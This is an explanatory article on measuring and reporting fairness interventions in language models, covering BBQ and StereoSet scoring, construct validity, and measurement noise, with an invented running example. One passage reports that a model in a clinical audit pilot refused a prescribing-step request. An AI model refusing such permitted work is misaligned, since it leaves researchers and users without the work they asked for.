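# Reporting the scope of fairness interventions in language models

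## What a fairness intervention is and what a report about one claims

A fairness intervention is a change to a language model's training data, weights, internal activity, prompts or outputs that is meant to reduce unequal or stereotyped treatment of social groups. Language models learn from very large collections of human writing, and they pick up its stereotypes along with its grammar. In their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) define social bias broadly, as unequal treatment or outcomes for different groups, rooted in historical and structural differences of power. This definition covers both how a text portrays people and who gets a job or a loan. They call a model "debiased" if someone has applied an intervention to it, whether or not the intervention worked. Whether it worked has to be measured, and most of the difficulty in reporting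 these results lies in that measurement.

### The main kinds of intervention

Gallegos and colleagues sort interventions by whether they act on the model's inputs, during training, while the finished model runs, or on its outputs. Five kinds of intervention are common.

Retraining on balanced data is the oldest of the five ideas. The developer copies sentences from the training text, swaps "he" with "she" and "king" with "queen" in the copies, and trains the model on both versions, so that "doctor" appears about as often near "he" as near "she".

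Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Researchers can also edit them directly. In one method, which *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared with seven others, the researcher first trains a copy of the model to give stereotyped answers, records how far each weight moved, and then shifts the original model's weights by the same amounts in the opposite direction.

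Steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text, without changing its weights. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, steered models that screen job applicants. They fed in texts that differed in a person's race or gender, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing the attribute. When the model read a résumé, they shifted its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, which left the model much less information for telling candidates apart by race or gender.

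Prompting a model to avoid bias requires no access to its internals. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried to reduce gender bias by putting an instruction at the start of each test item. The instruction began "Please respond without gender stereotypes or bias" and then gave examples of neutral statements.

Filtering works on text that the model has already written. A simple filter might search a draft job advertisement for gendered words and replace them before anybody reads it. Xu and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the model is shown its first answer and asked to remove any bias from it. They classify this method as prompting, so the kinds of intervention are not sharply distinct.

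The kind of intervention also limits which models a study can cover. Xu and colleagues report prompting results for gpt-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, but no training or weight-editing results for it. Evidence about steering and weight editing comes mostly from models whose weights anyone can download.

### How BBQ and StereoSet produce a score

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the multiple-choice test that much of this literature relies on. Each item opens with a short scene. In one, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is "Who is bad at math?" The model can choose the girl, the boy, or some wording of "unknown". The item is called ambiguous because the scene doesn't give the answer, so "unknown" is correct. A longer, disambiguated version adds a sentence that does give the answer. Every scene also comes with the opposite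 question, here "Who is good at math?" A model that picks "the girl" for both questions gives one stereotyped and one counter-stereotyped answer, which cancel out. *BBQ* contains 58,492 items generated from 325 such templates, covering nine categories such as age, religion and disability, and two combinations of categories.

To get the score for ambiguous questions, let S be the number of stereotyped answers ("the girl" is bad at maths, "the boy" is good at it), C the number of counter-stereotyped answers, and U the number of "unknown" answers. Parrish and colleagues multiply the error rate by the lean among the answers that name somebody:

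(1 − accuracy) × (2S / (S + C) − 1)

On an ambiguous question every answer except "unknown" is wrong, so the error rate is (S + C) / (S + C + U). The lean simplifies to (S − C) / (S + C). In the product the S + C cancels, which leaves

bias score = (S − C) / (S + C + U)

or stereotyped answers minus counter-stereotyped answers, divided by all answers. The original paper is slightly confusing here, because it writes the lean with the symbol for the disambiguated score. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, take this to mean the same formula applied to the ambiguous items, which fits the paper's statement that it computes the two scores separately. *KoBBQ* (2023), a Korean version of the test, prints the short form directly.

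The score runs from −1 to 1 (Parrish and colleagues print it as −100% to 100%), and 0 means no lean either way. If a model answers 1,000 ambiguous questions with 260 stereotyped answers, 140 counter-stereotyped answers and 600 of "unknown", its score is (260 − 140) / 1,000, or 0.12. If an intervention then makes it name a person half as often, with 130 stereotyped answers, 70 counter-stereotyped answers and 800 of "unknown", the score drops to 0.06. Users would see fewer stereotyped answers, but the lean is unchanged, because 65 per cent of the answers that name someone are stereotyped in both cases. As Li and colleagues point out, a model that never names anyone scores a perfect 0. On disambiguated questions the score is the lean alone, not multiplied by an error rate, so the two BBQ scores can move in different directions.

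StereoSet (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), the other very common test, uses a model's probabilities instead of its answers. It gives the model a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped way to complete the same passage, such as "soft" or "determined" in a sentence about what girls are like. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model assigns the stereotyped version the higher probability, and the ideal score is 50.

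### What a score stands for

Nobody can observe a tendency to stereotype directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrowed terms from the social sciences for this situation. The construct is what a researcher wants to measure, and the operationalisation is the procedure that turns it into a number. One of their examples is socioeconomic status, which a researcher might operationalise as income. This would place a wealthy artist who earns very little far too low. In fairness research, the construct is usually something like a model's tendency to stereotype, and the operationalisation is the combination of test items, prompt wording and scoring rule. Two studies that both "use BBQ" can differ in their prompt wording and scoring rule.

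Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when irrelevant details of the measurement change. If an adult's measured height varies by several inches from one day to the next, the measurement is unreliable. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the stated construct. Jacobs and Wallach quote a short question for each, "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. They add that validity is always a matter of degree, so a test can't be declared "validated" once and for all.

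External validity is how far a result holds for models, prompts, languages and uses that nobody tested. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) includes "different technological configurations" in its definition, alongside different cultures and populations. In simple hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, instructions against bias left almost no gap between groups. When they added realistic details to the prompts, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a rule to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 per cent under the same kind of instruction.

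### Seed, checkpoint, size, family and architecture

How far a result extends across models depends on how the models differ, and they differ at several levels.

The smallest difference is the seed, the number that determines a training run's random starting weights and the random order of its training text. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, that differed only in their seeds. They then measured how closely each copy's handling of pronouns followed the actual gender split of occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the copies. Further training on pronoun-swapped text lowered the average from 0.423 to 0.261, but the treated copies still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. Somebody who compared one treated copy with one untreated copy from a different seed could easily have concluded that the further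 training raised the correlation.

A checkpoint is a particular set of trained weights. Two checkpoints can share an architecture and respond very differently to the same intervention. Xu and colleagues scored models by the percentage of ambiguous BBQ questions they answered without the stereotype. Their weight-editing method raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 52.41% to 82.77%. The score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but went through different later training, rose only from 46.75% to 49.61%.

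Size is the number of weights, also called parameters. A family is a developer's line of related models, usually with a common design, training data and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces for the model). The Qwen2.5 family, for example, includes models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Architecture is the design of the network, as distinct from its size, training data and weights. Separate families can share much of their architecture. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) present a method for networks with gated linear units, a type of layer found in both the Llama and the Salamandra models. They tested it on Llama-3.2 models and Salamandra-2B, none of them above 3 billion parameters, which is a much narrower range than all networks with gated linear units.

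When authors concede that their evidence comes from "a single architecture", they often mean one checkpoint, or two or three sizes from one family. Taken literally, the phrase overstates the coverage, because it suggests that the result holds across the seeds, sizes, training data and developers that one architecture can include. Authors can avoid this problem by naming the exact checkpoints they tested.

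### Four claims in one sentence

According to Li and colleagues, "our method improves BBQ" is among the most common empirical claims in bias mitigation. It is easily broadened to "our method reduces bias in language models", which makes four claims. Any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

In the claim "our method reduces bias in language models", the word "bias" implies that the number that went down measures stereotyping or unequal treatment, and not, for example, how readily the model answers at all. "Reduces" implies that the change is larger than rewording the prompt or reshuffling the options would produce, and large enough to matter. "Our method" implies a cause. The steering direction may have caused the change, or any disturbance of the same strength might have done so. "Language models", without qualification, covers every existing model and, read broadly, future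 ones too.

This division comes from the social scientists Shadish, Cook and Campbell, who distinguish construct validity, statistical conclusion validity, internal validity and external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies their scheme to experiments that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others. The scheme fits fairness studies imperfectly because their subjects are models, and researchers pick models that are free to download and run on the available hardware, not a random sample. The central advice to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration still applies.

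In Li and colleagues' experiments, steering lowered the ambiguous BBQ score of Qwen2.5-7B in all 11 categories tested, but lowered the disambiguated score in only 8. On Llama-3.2-3B, the ambiguous score did not change in any of six categories, while the disambiguated score fell in all six. The claim "Steering lowers the ambiguous BBQ score" is therefore true of Qwen2.5-7B but not of Llama-3.2-3B. Researchers could defend the vaguer claim "Steering reduces bias" for either model by choosing a score that fell.

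### A running example: one method, eight models

The following study and its numbers are invented. A team develops a steering method on a language model called A. The method lowers model A's BBQ score for ambiguous questions from 0.12 to 0.05. This means that surplus stereotyped answers fall from 12 per hundred questions to 5. The team then runs the method on seven more models, B to H. The table lists all eight by starting score.

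| Model | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.03 | 0.05 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.08 | +0.01 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| F | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| A (used to develop the method) | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| G | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| H | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

The bias score fell on six models and rose on two. The team then notices that the method worked only on models with a starting score above 0.08, and on all of them. It writes in its abstract that the method reduces bias in language models with a starting score above 0.08.

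All four claims are still open. The table gives one kind of score from one test, so we cannot tell from it whether the models stereotype less or just answer "unknown" more often. It doesn't show how much the scores vary when nothing relevant changes, so we also cannot tell whether the drops of 0.03 on D and E and the small rises on B and C are noise. There is no comparison treatment, such as steering in a random direction. For the claim about the population, the team has only eight models, one of which it used to build the method. It also found its condition in the same eight results it now offers as support.

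## Saying what was measured and showing that the score measures it

The team in the running example can say that a BBQ score fell on six models. To make a claim about stereotyping, it has to name the harm and the people who bear it, define the construct, choose a test and scoring rule that fit the definition, and then gather evidence that the scores measure the construct. This order is easy to reverse, because BBQ and StereoSet already exist and anyone can write a definition to fit them afterwards.

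### The harm and the people who bear it

Researchers call it representational harm when a biased model portrays a group in a demeaning way or leaves it out altogether, and allocative harm when the model helps to distribute jobs, loans or other resources unfairly. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022), a guide to designing bias measures, recommends deciding which harms a score should predict before building the test. BBQ's scenes about maths classes relate most directly to representational harm. If a paper opens with discrimination in hiring and then reports only BBQ, its readers need a reason to think the score bears on hiring.

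A difference between groups is not automatically a harm. A system that detects heart disease may have to take a patient's sex into account, for example. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, therefore split a claim of unfairness into the harm or benefit at stake, the morally arbitrary factors that should make no difference to it, and the morally decisive factors that can justify a difference. For a model that screens job applicants, these might be the chance of an interview, the applicant's gender and the applicant's qualifications. Their condition for fairness is

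F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

where b is the harm or benefit, s and s′ are any two groups, d is the level of the decisive factors, and F is the distribution of outcomes that the system produces. In words, equally qualified applicants have the same prospects whichever group they belong to. Much of the moral disagreement is about d. If years of unbroken employment count as a qualification, a model can meet the condition while it rejects many women who took time off to raise children. If only skills count, the same model may fail.

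### From a broad idea to a score

Political scientists have long had this problem with concepts such as democracy. Robert Adcock and David Collier, in *Measurement Validity* (2001), proposed a framework that many later authors have adopted. It has four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word, and the systematised concept is the explicit definition that a researcher adopts. An indicator is a procedure for scoring cases, and the scores are its results. In the running example, the chain could look like this:

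| Level | Running example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "stereotyping" |
| Systematised concept | When a question gives no basis for choosing between two people, the model tends to choose the one who fits a stereotype |
| Indicator | BBQ's ambiguous questions, a fixed prompt and the formula (S − C) / (S + C + U) |
| Score | 0.12 for model A before steering, 0.05 after |

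Someone who objects that stereotyping also includes insulting a group is disputing the definition, while someone who objects that BBQ's questions are a poor test of the definition in the table is disputing the measurement. Adcock and Collier wanted to keep these disputes separate. One of their examples is a score of 5 out of 10 for democracy in Mexico before 2000. Nobody can tell whether that score is right without knowing which definition of democracy the researcher used.

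Measurement validity, in their sense, takes the definition as given and concerns only whether the scores reflect it. Construct validity is often broader. Jacobs and Wallach, for instance, include whether people contest the construct and what happens when institutions use the scores. But the two terms have become near-synonyms in psychological testing, and many papers on language models treat them as one. A reader can usually tell which is meant by checking whether the authors question their definition.

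Jacobs and Wallach brought this kind of thinking to fairness research, arguing that many known harms arise from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation. One of their examples is software that US health-care providers used to pick patients for extra help. It measured need by the cost of care. Because Black patients had poorer access to care, their care had cost less than that of white patients with the same needs, and only 18 per cent of the patients one such model picked were Black.

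Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, later applied the four levels to generative AI. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. They choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Then they list linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and define the score as the number of times these patterns occur. They do all of this before anyone trains annotators or writes scoring code, so people who can't read code can object to it. Such critics might point out that the list leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

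According to Wallach and colleagues, StereoSet lacks this intermediate step. It defines stereotypes in general terms but doesn't explain which observable behaviour of a model counts as stereotyping. The crowdworkers who helped build the test had to use their own understanding to decide, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

A definition should also state what a good result would be. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, examined 90 bias tests from 77 papers. For 11 per cent of the tests they could not tell which bias the test was meant to measure, and for 22 per cent they could not tell how a good model would behave. In one test, the model had to fill in the country in a sentence that said people from there were pirates. It is unclear whether an unbiased model should give every country the same probability,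 because doing so would ignore the fact that Austria, unlike Somalia, has no coast.

The definition in the table above is still too loose to show whether the running example's method worked. If model A answers 1,000 ambiguous questions, either of the outcomes below would produce its score of 0.05.

| Model A | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | "Unknown" | Score | Stereotyped share of answers that name someone |
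|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 260 | 140 | 600 | 0.12 | 65% |
| After: fewer guesses | 108 | 58 | 834 | 0.05 | 65% |
| After: weaker lean | 225 | 175 | 600 | 0.05 | 56% |

Getting the model to guess less often is a large success if the construct is how often users see a stereotyped answer, but no success if the construct is how strongly the model favours the stereotype when it does guess. Reducing that preference is a modest success under the first definition. The team has to choose a definition before seeing the counts, and then publish the counts along with the score.

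### When nobody agrees on the definition

One objection is that nobody can show that a score measures fairness, because people have never agreed on what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach accept that people disagree. They call fairness an essentially contested construct and illustrate this with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements can be true, and when the groups' rates of reoffending differ, a program like COMPAS can't equalise both quantities. The two sides were measuring different kinds of fairness, so better measurement would not have settled their disagreement.

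Measurement is still worthwhile despite this objection, because researchers can check a test against a stated definition even if many people reject that definition. For example, one person may want a model to reflect the real gender split of occupations and another may want it to make no link between gender and occupation, but both can agree on whether a test detects such a link. Van der Wal and colleagues compare this to research on intelligence, which has progressed without an agreed definition, but add that researchers must then be very explicit about their assumptions.

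This reply narrows the claim. A team that adopts the definition in the table may claim that its method reduces stereotyped guessing when the answer is missing, but not that it makes models fair. A precise definition can also be a bad one, and no evidence about the scores will show that.

### Four kinds of evidence

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity. Content, convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence are the most useful for BBQ and StereoSet, because a research team can collect them with ordinary experiments and some help from outside experts.

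A test has content validity if its items cover everything in the definition and nothing else. To check this, a team would list the parts of its definition, sort the test items under them, and ask people from the groups concerned to judge a sample. For BBQ, this could reveal that the items cover stereotypes familiar in the United States but not those of the country where the model will be used. StereoSet combines four domains of stereotypes into one overall score. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest testing whether the overall score predicts harm better than the separate scores do, and whether the items group together statistically as the test's design implies. If the items don't group this way, an intervention could improve the overall score by changing only one domain.

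Sometimes the items are faulty. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) catalogues pitfalls in datasets of this kind, including StereoSet. According to Truong and colleagues' summary, these include typos, missing words, sentence pairs that differ in more than one way, and comparisons between groups or attributes that aren't comparable. If two sentences differ in grammar as well as in the group they mention, a model may prefer one for its grammar. An intervention that changes such preferences will change the score without affecting stereotypes. A team that still uses StereoSet should inspect its items and report the result with and without the defective ones.

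Convergent evidence comes from agreement with other measures of the same construct. The team could test its eight models on BBQ, on StereoSet and on short stories that people rate for stereotypes, and see whether the three measures rank the models similarly. Eight models are too few for a precise correlation, but enough to reveal a gross mismatch. For an intervention, changes in scores matter more than their levels. The models whose BBQ score fell furthest should also write less stereotyped stories than before, and if the story ratings stay the same, the drop in BBQ scores lacks convergent evidence. Measures can also agree because they share an error. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS would probably agree with other programs that also treat arrests as a record of crimes. Even two good measures won't match perfectly, since scores shift with the wording of a prompt.

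Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not mainly reflect something else. For BBQ, the most likely alternative is the ability to notice that a text doesn't contain the answer. A model that gains this ability will answer "unknown" more often, whatever stereotypes it has learned. The team could write ambiguous questions that involve no social groups, such as which of two trains was late, and run them before and after steering. If "unknown" answers rise as much on these questions as on BBQ, the method has probably made the model more cautious in general.

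Weak models cause the opposite problem. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that a small model may look unbiased only because it fails to understand the prompt and answers roughly at random. On BBQ, random answers are stereotyped about as often as counter-stereotyped, which gives a bias score near 0. On StereoSet, random preferences give a score of about 50. These are the ideal scores on the two benchmarks, so an intervention that damages a model enough to make its answers random will appear to have removed its bias.

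Predictive evidence connects the score to an outcome outside the test. The team would choose the outcome in advance, such as the gap in interview rates when a model screens matched résumés, and check whether BBQ scores predict it across models. It would then check whether the gap shrinks when the BBQ score drops. This takes substantial resources, and the outcome also needs a sound measure, but this evidence is the most relevant to someone who wants to use the model.

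The best-known failure of this kind involves word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. Early researchers called an embedding biased if, for example, the numbers for "manager" were closer to those for male words than female words. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reported that such scores did not reliably predict bias in the applications that used the embeddings. Two years later, in the review of 90 bias tests, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study that had shown a clear link between the two for systems that generate text. Even so, 68 per cent of the tests measured only the underlying model, not an application.

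### What reviews of existing benchmarks found

Authors often skip this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks for large language models from six leading conferences. A keyword search and a language model narrowed 46,114 articles to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445. Of the 445, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, though almost half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted modest evidence, such as an argument that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

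These figures describe the field as a whole. Most of the 445 benchmarks measure abilities such as reasoning or programming, so fairness tests could be better or worse. Classifying the papers also involved judgement, and when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They dropped four on which the models scored too much alike and four with formatting problems, which left 48. Then they compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. Two benchmarks for the same concept should rank the models similarly, and more so than two benchmarks for different concepts.

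Bias benchmarks often gave conflicting results. Models' rankings on BBQ's gender questions were closer to their rankings on BBQ's race questions than to those on other tests of gender bias, so the design of the test affected the rankings more than the group it was about. BBQ accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 stronger (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

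This finding is about accuracy and doesn't transfer directly to the bias score used in the running example. But for ambiguous questions, the bias score also depends on the error rate, so a model that reasons better and guesses less will get a better bias score if its lean stays the same. Reporting the lean separately would show that it hadn't changed.

Desai and colleagues note that bias may not be a single thing, in which case good tests of its different parts could agree only weakly. They also did not adjust for general ability, which raises scores on many benchmarks at once and may account for some of the link between BBQ and reasoning. The results held for models released before and after October 2024, so they do not seem peculiar to one generation. The safest conclusion for someone reporting an intervention is that higher BBQ accuracy is weak evidence of less bias unless reasoning scores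 stayed the same.

### Bias that remains inside the model

An intervention can also remove the part of a bias that a test detects and leave the rest. Early methods for debiasing word embeddings found the direction that separates male from female words and removed it from words such as "nurse". Bias scores necessarily fell, because they measured position along that direction. In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg showed that much of the bias remained, since words with a female stereotype still lay close to one another, as did words with a male stereotype.

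Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found a related problem in much newer models. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, one typical of White Americans and the other of Black Americans, and gave them to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The model approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with White names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, split 12 to 10, so an audit of the outputs would have found nothing wrong.

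Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two versions of an application grew from layer to layer until the last, where it almost disappeared. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with White names and pushed their activations towards those for Black names. In some middle layers, the strongest push turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing applications with Black names the other way changed few decisions. As a control, they repeated the experiment with differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect.

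In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on approved applications with Black names, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable reversals, although that model's decisions were also even-handed and its internal differences also grew.

The experiment shows that information about race was still present in Gemma and could change its decisions under the right conditions. This doesn't prove that Gemma discriminates. The strongest push was 40 times the average difference, which would not occur in ordinary use. How much the result matters depends on how the construct is defined. If it is defined as equal approval rates on applications like these, the 1,500 pairs are direct evidence, and the internal differences do not refute it. But equal outputs can't support a claim that a method removed racial information from the model.

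In a middle case, a team expects equal outputs to persist in settings it has not tested. Van der Wal and colleagues see internal measurements as useful here because they can be signs of behaviour that might appear in a new context, though these signs still need testing. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, instructions against bias worked in simple prompts but not in realistic ones, which shows why such signs are useful. Internal scores are no substitute for measuring outputs, as the history of word embeddings shows. A team that can measure both should report both and state which one its claim is based on.

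### Why an intervention needs more evidence than an audit

A flawed test gives a misleading score when it is used to audit a model. When it is used to develop an intervention, it also affects the design, because developers try several layers, strengths and prompts and keep whatever gives the lowest score. If the score can fall either because stereotyping weakens or because of some quirk in the test, this search will favour whichever is easier to achieve.

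Schools have run into the same problem. Jacobs and Wallach describe American districts that rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores and used the ratings to decide who kept their jobs. This encouraged teachers to "teach to the test". Students' scores are related to good teaching, but less closely once people have a strong reason to raise the scores by other means.

The "unknown" option is probably the easiest quirk of BBQ to exploit, but a method could also exploit the multiple-choice format. Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. A method tuned on multiple-choice questions may therefore change how a model answers them but have little effect on the text it writes.

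Earlier evidence that a test is valid does not remove this risk. Even if BBQ perfectly ranked all untreated models by their tendency to stereotype, its scores could stop tracking that tendency after an intervention. Wallach and colleagues hold that researchers must re-examine validity whenever they use a measure in a new context, and a model altered to score well is a new context.

The most practical safeguard is to hold out at least one measure of the same construct during development, preferably one with a different format, and to report it whether or not it improved. Suppose the team in the running example chose its steering strength by watching model A's BBQ score. It could then have model A write short stories with and without steering, and ask people from the groups concerned to rate how stereotyped they are without knowing which were steered. If the steered stories are rated as stereotyped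 as the others, the drop from 0.12 to 0.05 is a change in how model A answers BBQ questions, and the abstract should describe it that way.

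## Checking that the measured change exceeds measurement noise

Even if the team has shown that its BBQ score measures what it is meant to measure, Model A's drop from 0.12 to 0.05 comes from a single comparison. Other questions or a reworded prompt might have given a smaller drop, or none. The noise floor is the change in score that such irrelevant variation produces on its own, and the team has no good reason to write "reduces" unless the drop exceeds it.

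Most fairness tests have up to five sources of such variation.

| Source | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| The questions in the test | Calculate a standard error from the individual answers |
| Decoding, the partly random choice of each next word | Run the same prompt several times |
| Wording and layout of the prompt | Repeat the before-and-after comparison with several equivalent prompts |
| Answer format | Repeat it with open answers instead of multiple choice |
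| The judge, a model that labels free-text answers | Have other models and some people label the same answers |

### The questions in the test

A test contains a sample of the questions its designers could have written. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

The counts given earlier for model A were only possibilities that fitted its score. Suppose the team now publishes the real ones. Before steering, 20 per cent of the answers were stereotyped and 8 per cent counter-stereotyped, which gives 0.12. After steering, the shares were 12 and 7 per cent, which gives 0.05. Count a stereotyped answer as +1, a counter-stereotyped answer as −1 and "unknown" as 0. The BBQ score is then the average, and if s and c are the two shares, the variance of a single answer is

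s + c − (s − c)²

This is 0.2656 before steering and 0.1875 after. If the two sets of answers were independent, their variances would add, so with 200 questions the standard error of the difference would be

√((0.2656 + 0.1875) / 200) ≈ 0.048

The drop of 0.07 is only about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is 0.015, and the same drop is more than 4.6 standard errors.

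This calculation doesn't account for the model answering the same questions both times. Some scenes produce a stereotyped answer with or without steering, and these add to the variance of both scores but don't contribute to the change. A paired analysis first subtracts the two answers to each question. Suppose that 38 of the 200 answers moved by one step, 26 away from the stereotype (for instance from "the girl" to "unknown") and 12 towards it. The average change is still −14/200, or −0.07, but the variance of the changes is 38/200 − 0.07², or about 0.185, and the standard error falls to 0.030. The drop is now 2.3 standard errors, with no additional data. Readers can't do this calculation from two published scores, so the team should release the answers to individual questions.

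Both calculations treat the questions as independent, but BBQ's questions are not, because its designers generated them from templates. *BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) adapted 140 of those templates to Bangladesh and produced 15,328 questions in each language, more than 100 per template. A model that stereotypes in one version of a template will often do so in the others. If each template supplies m questions and the answers within a template have correlation r, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. With 2,000 questions from 100 templates and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 4.8. The 2,000 questions then carry about as much information as 417 independent ones, and the unpaired result falls from 4.6 standard errors to about 2.1. The usual remedy is to resample whole templates instead of single questions when estimating the error.

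### The same prompt, run again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much this randomness affects clinical agents, which work through a patient's case in several steps. They wrote 16 fictional cases, ran each ten times without changing anything, and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no actions, such as whether to admit the patient.

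Their main model's answers differed in 8.7 per cent of these comparisons, a rate they call the instability floor. The rate was 2.2 per cent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs, an action for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest rates. Because the rate varies so much between models, a team can't use a figure measured on a different model.

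Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next word, removed the disagreement between repeated runs in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. At the same setting, runs of a model on a company's servers still disagreed in 2.3 per cent of comparisons. Taking a majority vote over five runs reduced the main model's noise floor by 39 per cent. Neither remedy suits a report on a system that gives users single, randomly sampled answers, because both test the model under different conditions from those users experience.

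The floor matters a great deal for audits that change only the patient's described group and count how often the action flips. Let p₀ be the probability of the action for one group and p₁ the probability for the other. With one run for each group, the expected flip rate is

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

A group's instability floor is how often two runs of the same prompt disagree, and the flip rate is how often runs that differ only in the group disagree. If a doctor's AI assistant recommends admission in 30 per cent of runs for one group and 40 per cent for the other, the average floor is 0.45 and the flip rate is 0.46. The gap of ten percentage points between groups raises the flip rate only one point above the floor, so a flip rate no higher than the floor is poor evidence of fairness.

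Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing the direction of the flips instead, using McNemar's test, which checks whether flips in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. Model A had 26 flips one way and 12 the other, and the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is about 0.03. The BBQ score already accounts for direction, so random flips make it less precise but don't raise it on average.

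The researchers also included control arms, comparisons in which nothing relevant changed. In a small pilot with four cases and six actions, repeating the reference patient's description word for word flipped 5 of the 24 actions, adding an irrelevant attribute (eye colour) flipped 2, and using an invented nationality flipped 1. Describing the patient as a Black woman insured by Medicaid flipped 6, which might have looked like discrimination if the identical description had not flipped 5. However, the model had refused the first request at the prescribing step, and the researchers then reworded only the reference patient's prompt. This invalidates two of the six actions in every comparison, so the counts illustrate the purpose of a control arm but do not give a usable estimate of measurement noise.

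A steering study can estimate measurement noise by running the untreated model twice and reporting the difference between those runs beside the change measured after steering. The treated model needs repeat runs too, since steering may make its answers more or less stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise running the conditions in shuffled order, so that an unannounced update to a hosted model doesn't affect only one condition.

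### Wording and layout

Tang, Truong and colleagues at Stanford University (*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, 2026) gave 13 models the same questions in 22 layouts. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The layouts combined 11 ways of presenting the answer options (such as letters, numbers, bullets or no list) with two orders for the reply, answer first or reasons first. They ran each layout five times, on 200 questions from each of nine BBQ categories and 250 from each of eight parts of Difference-Awareness, which tests whether a model recognises when groups should be treated differently.

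For each model and category, they calculated how much of the score's variance came from the layout; the rest came from repeat runs.

| Score | Median share due to layout | 10th to 90th percentile | Median after correction for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, disambiguated | 0.55 | 0.30 to 0.83 | 0.44 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 0.61 | 0.18 to 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Difference-Awareness, difference score | 0.90 | 0.65 to 0.98 | 0.88 |
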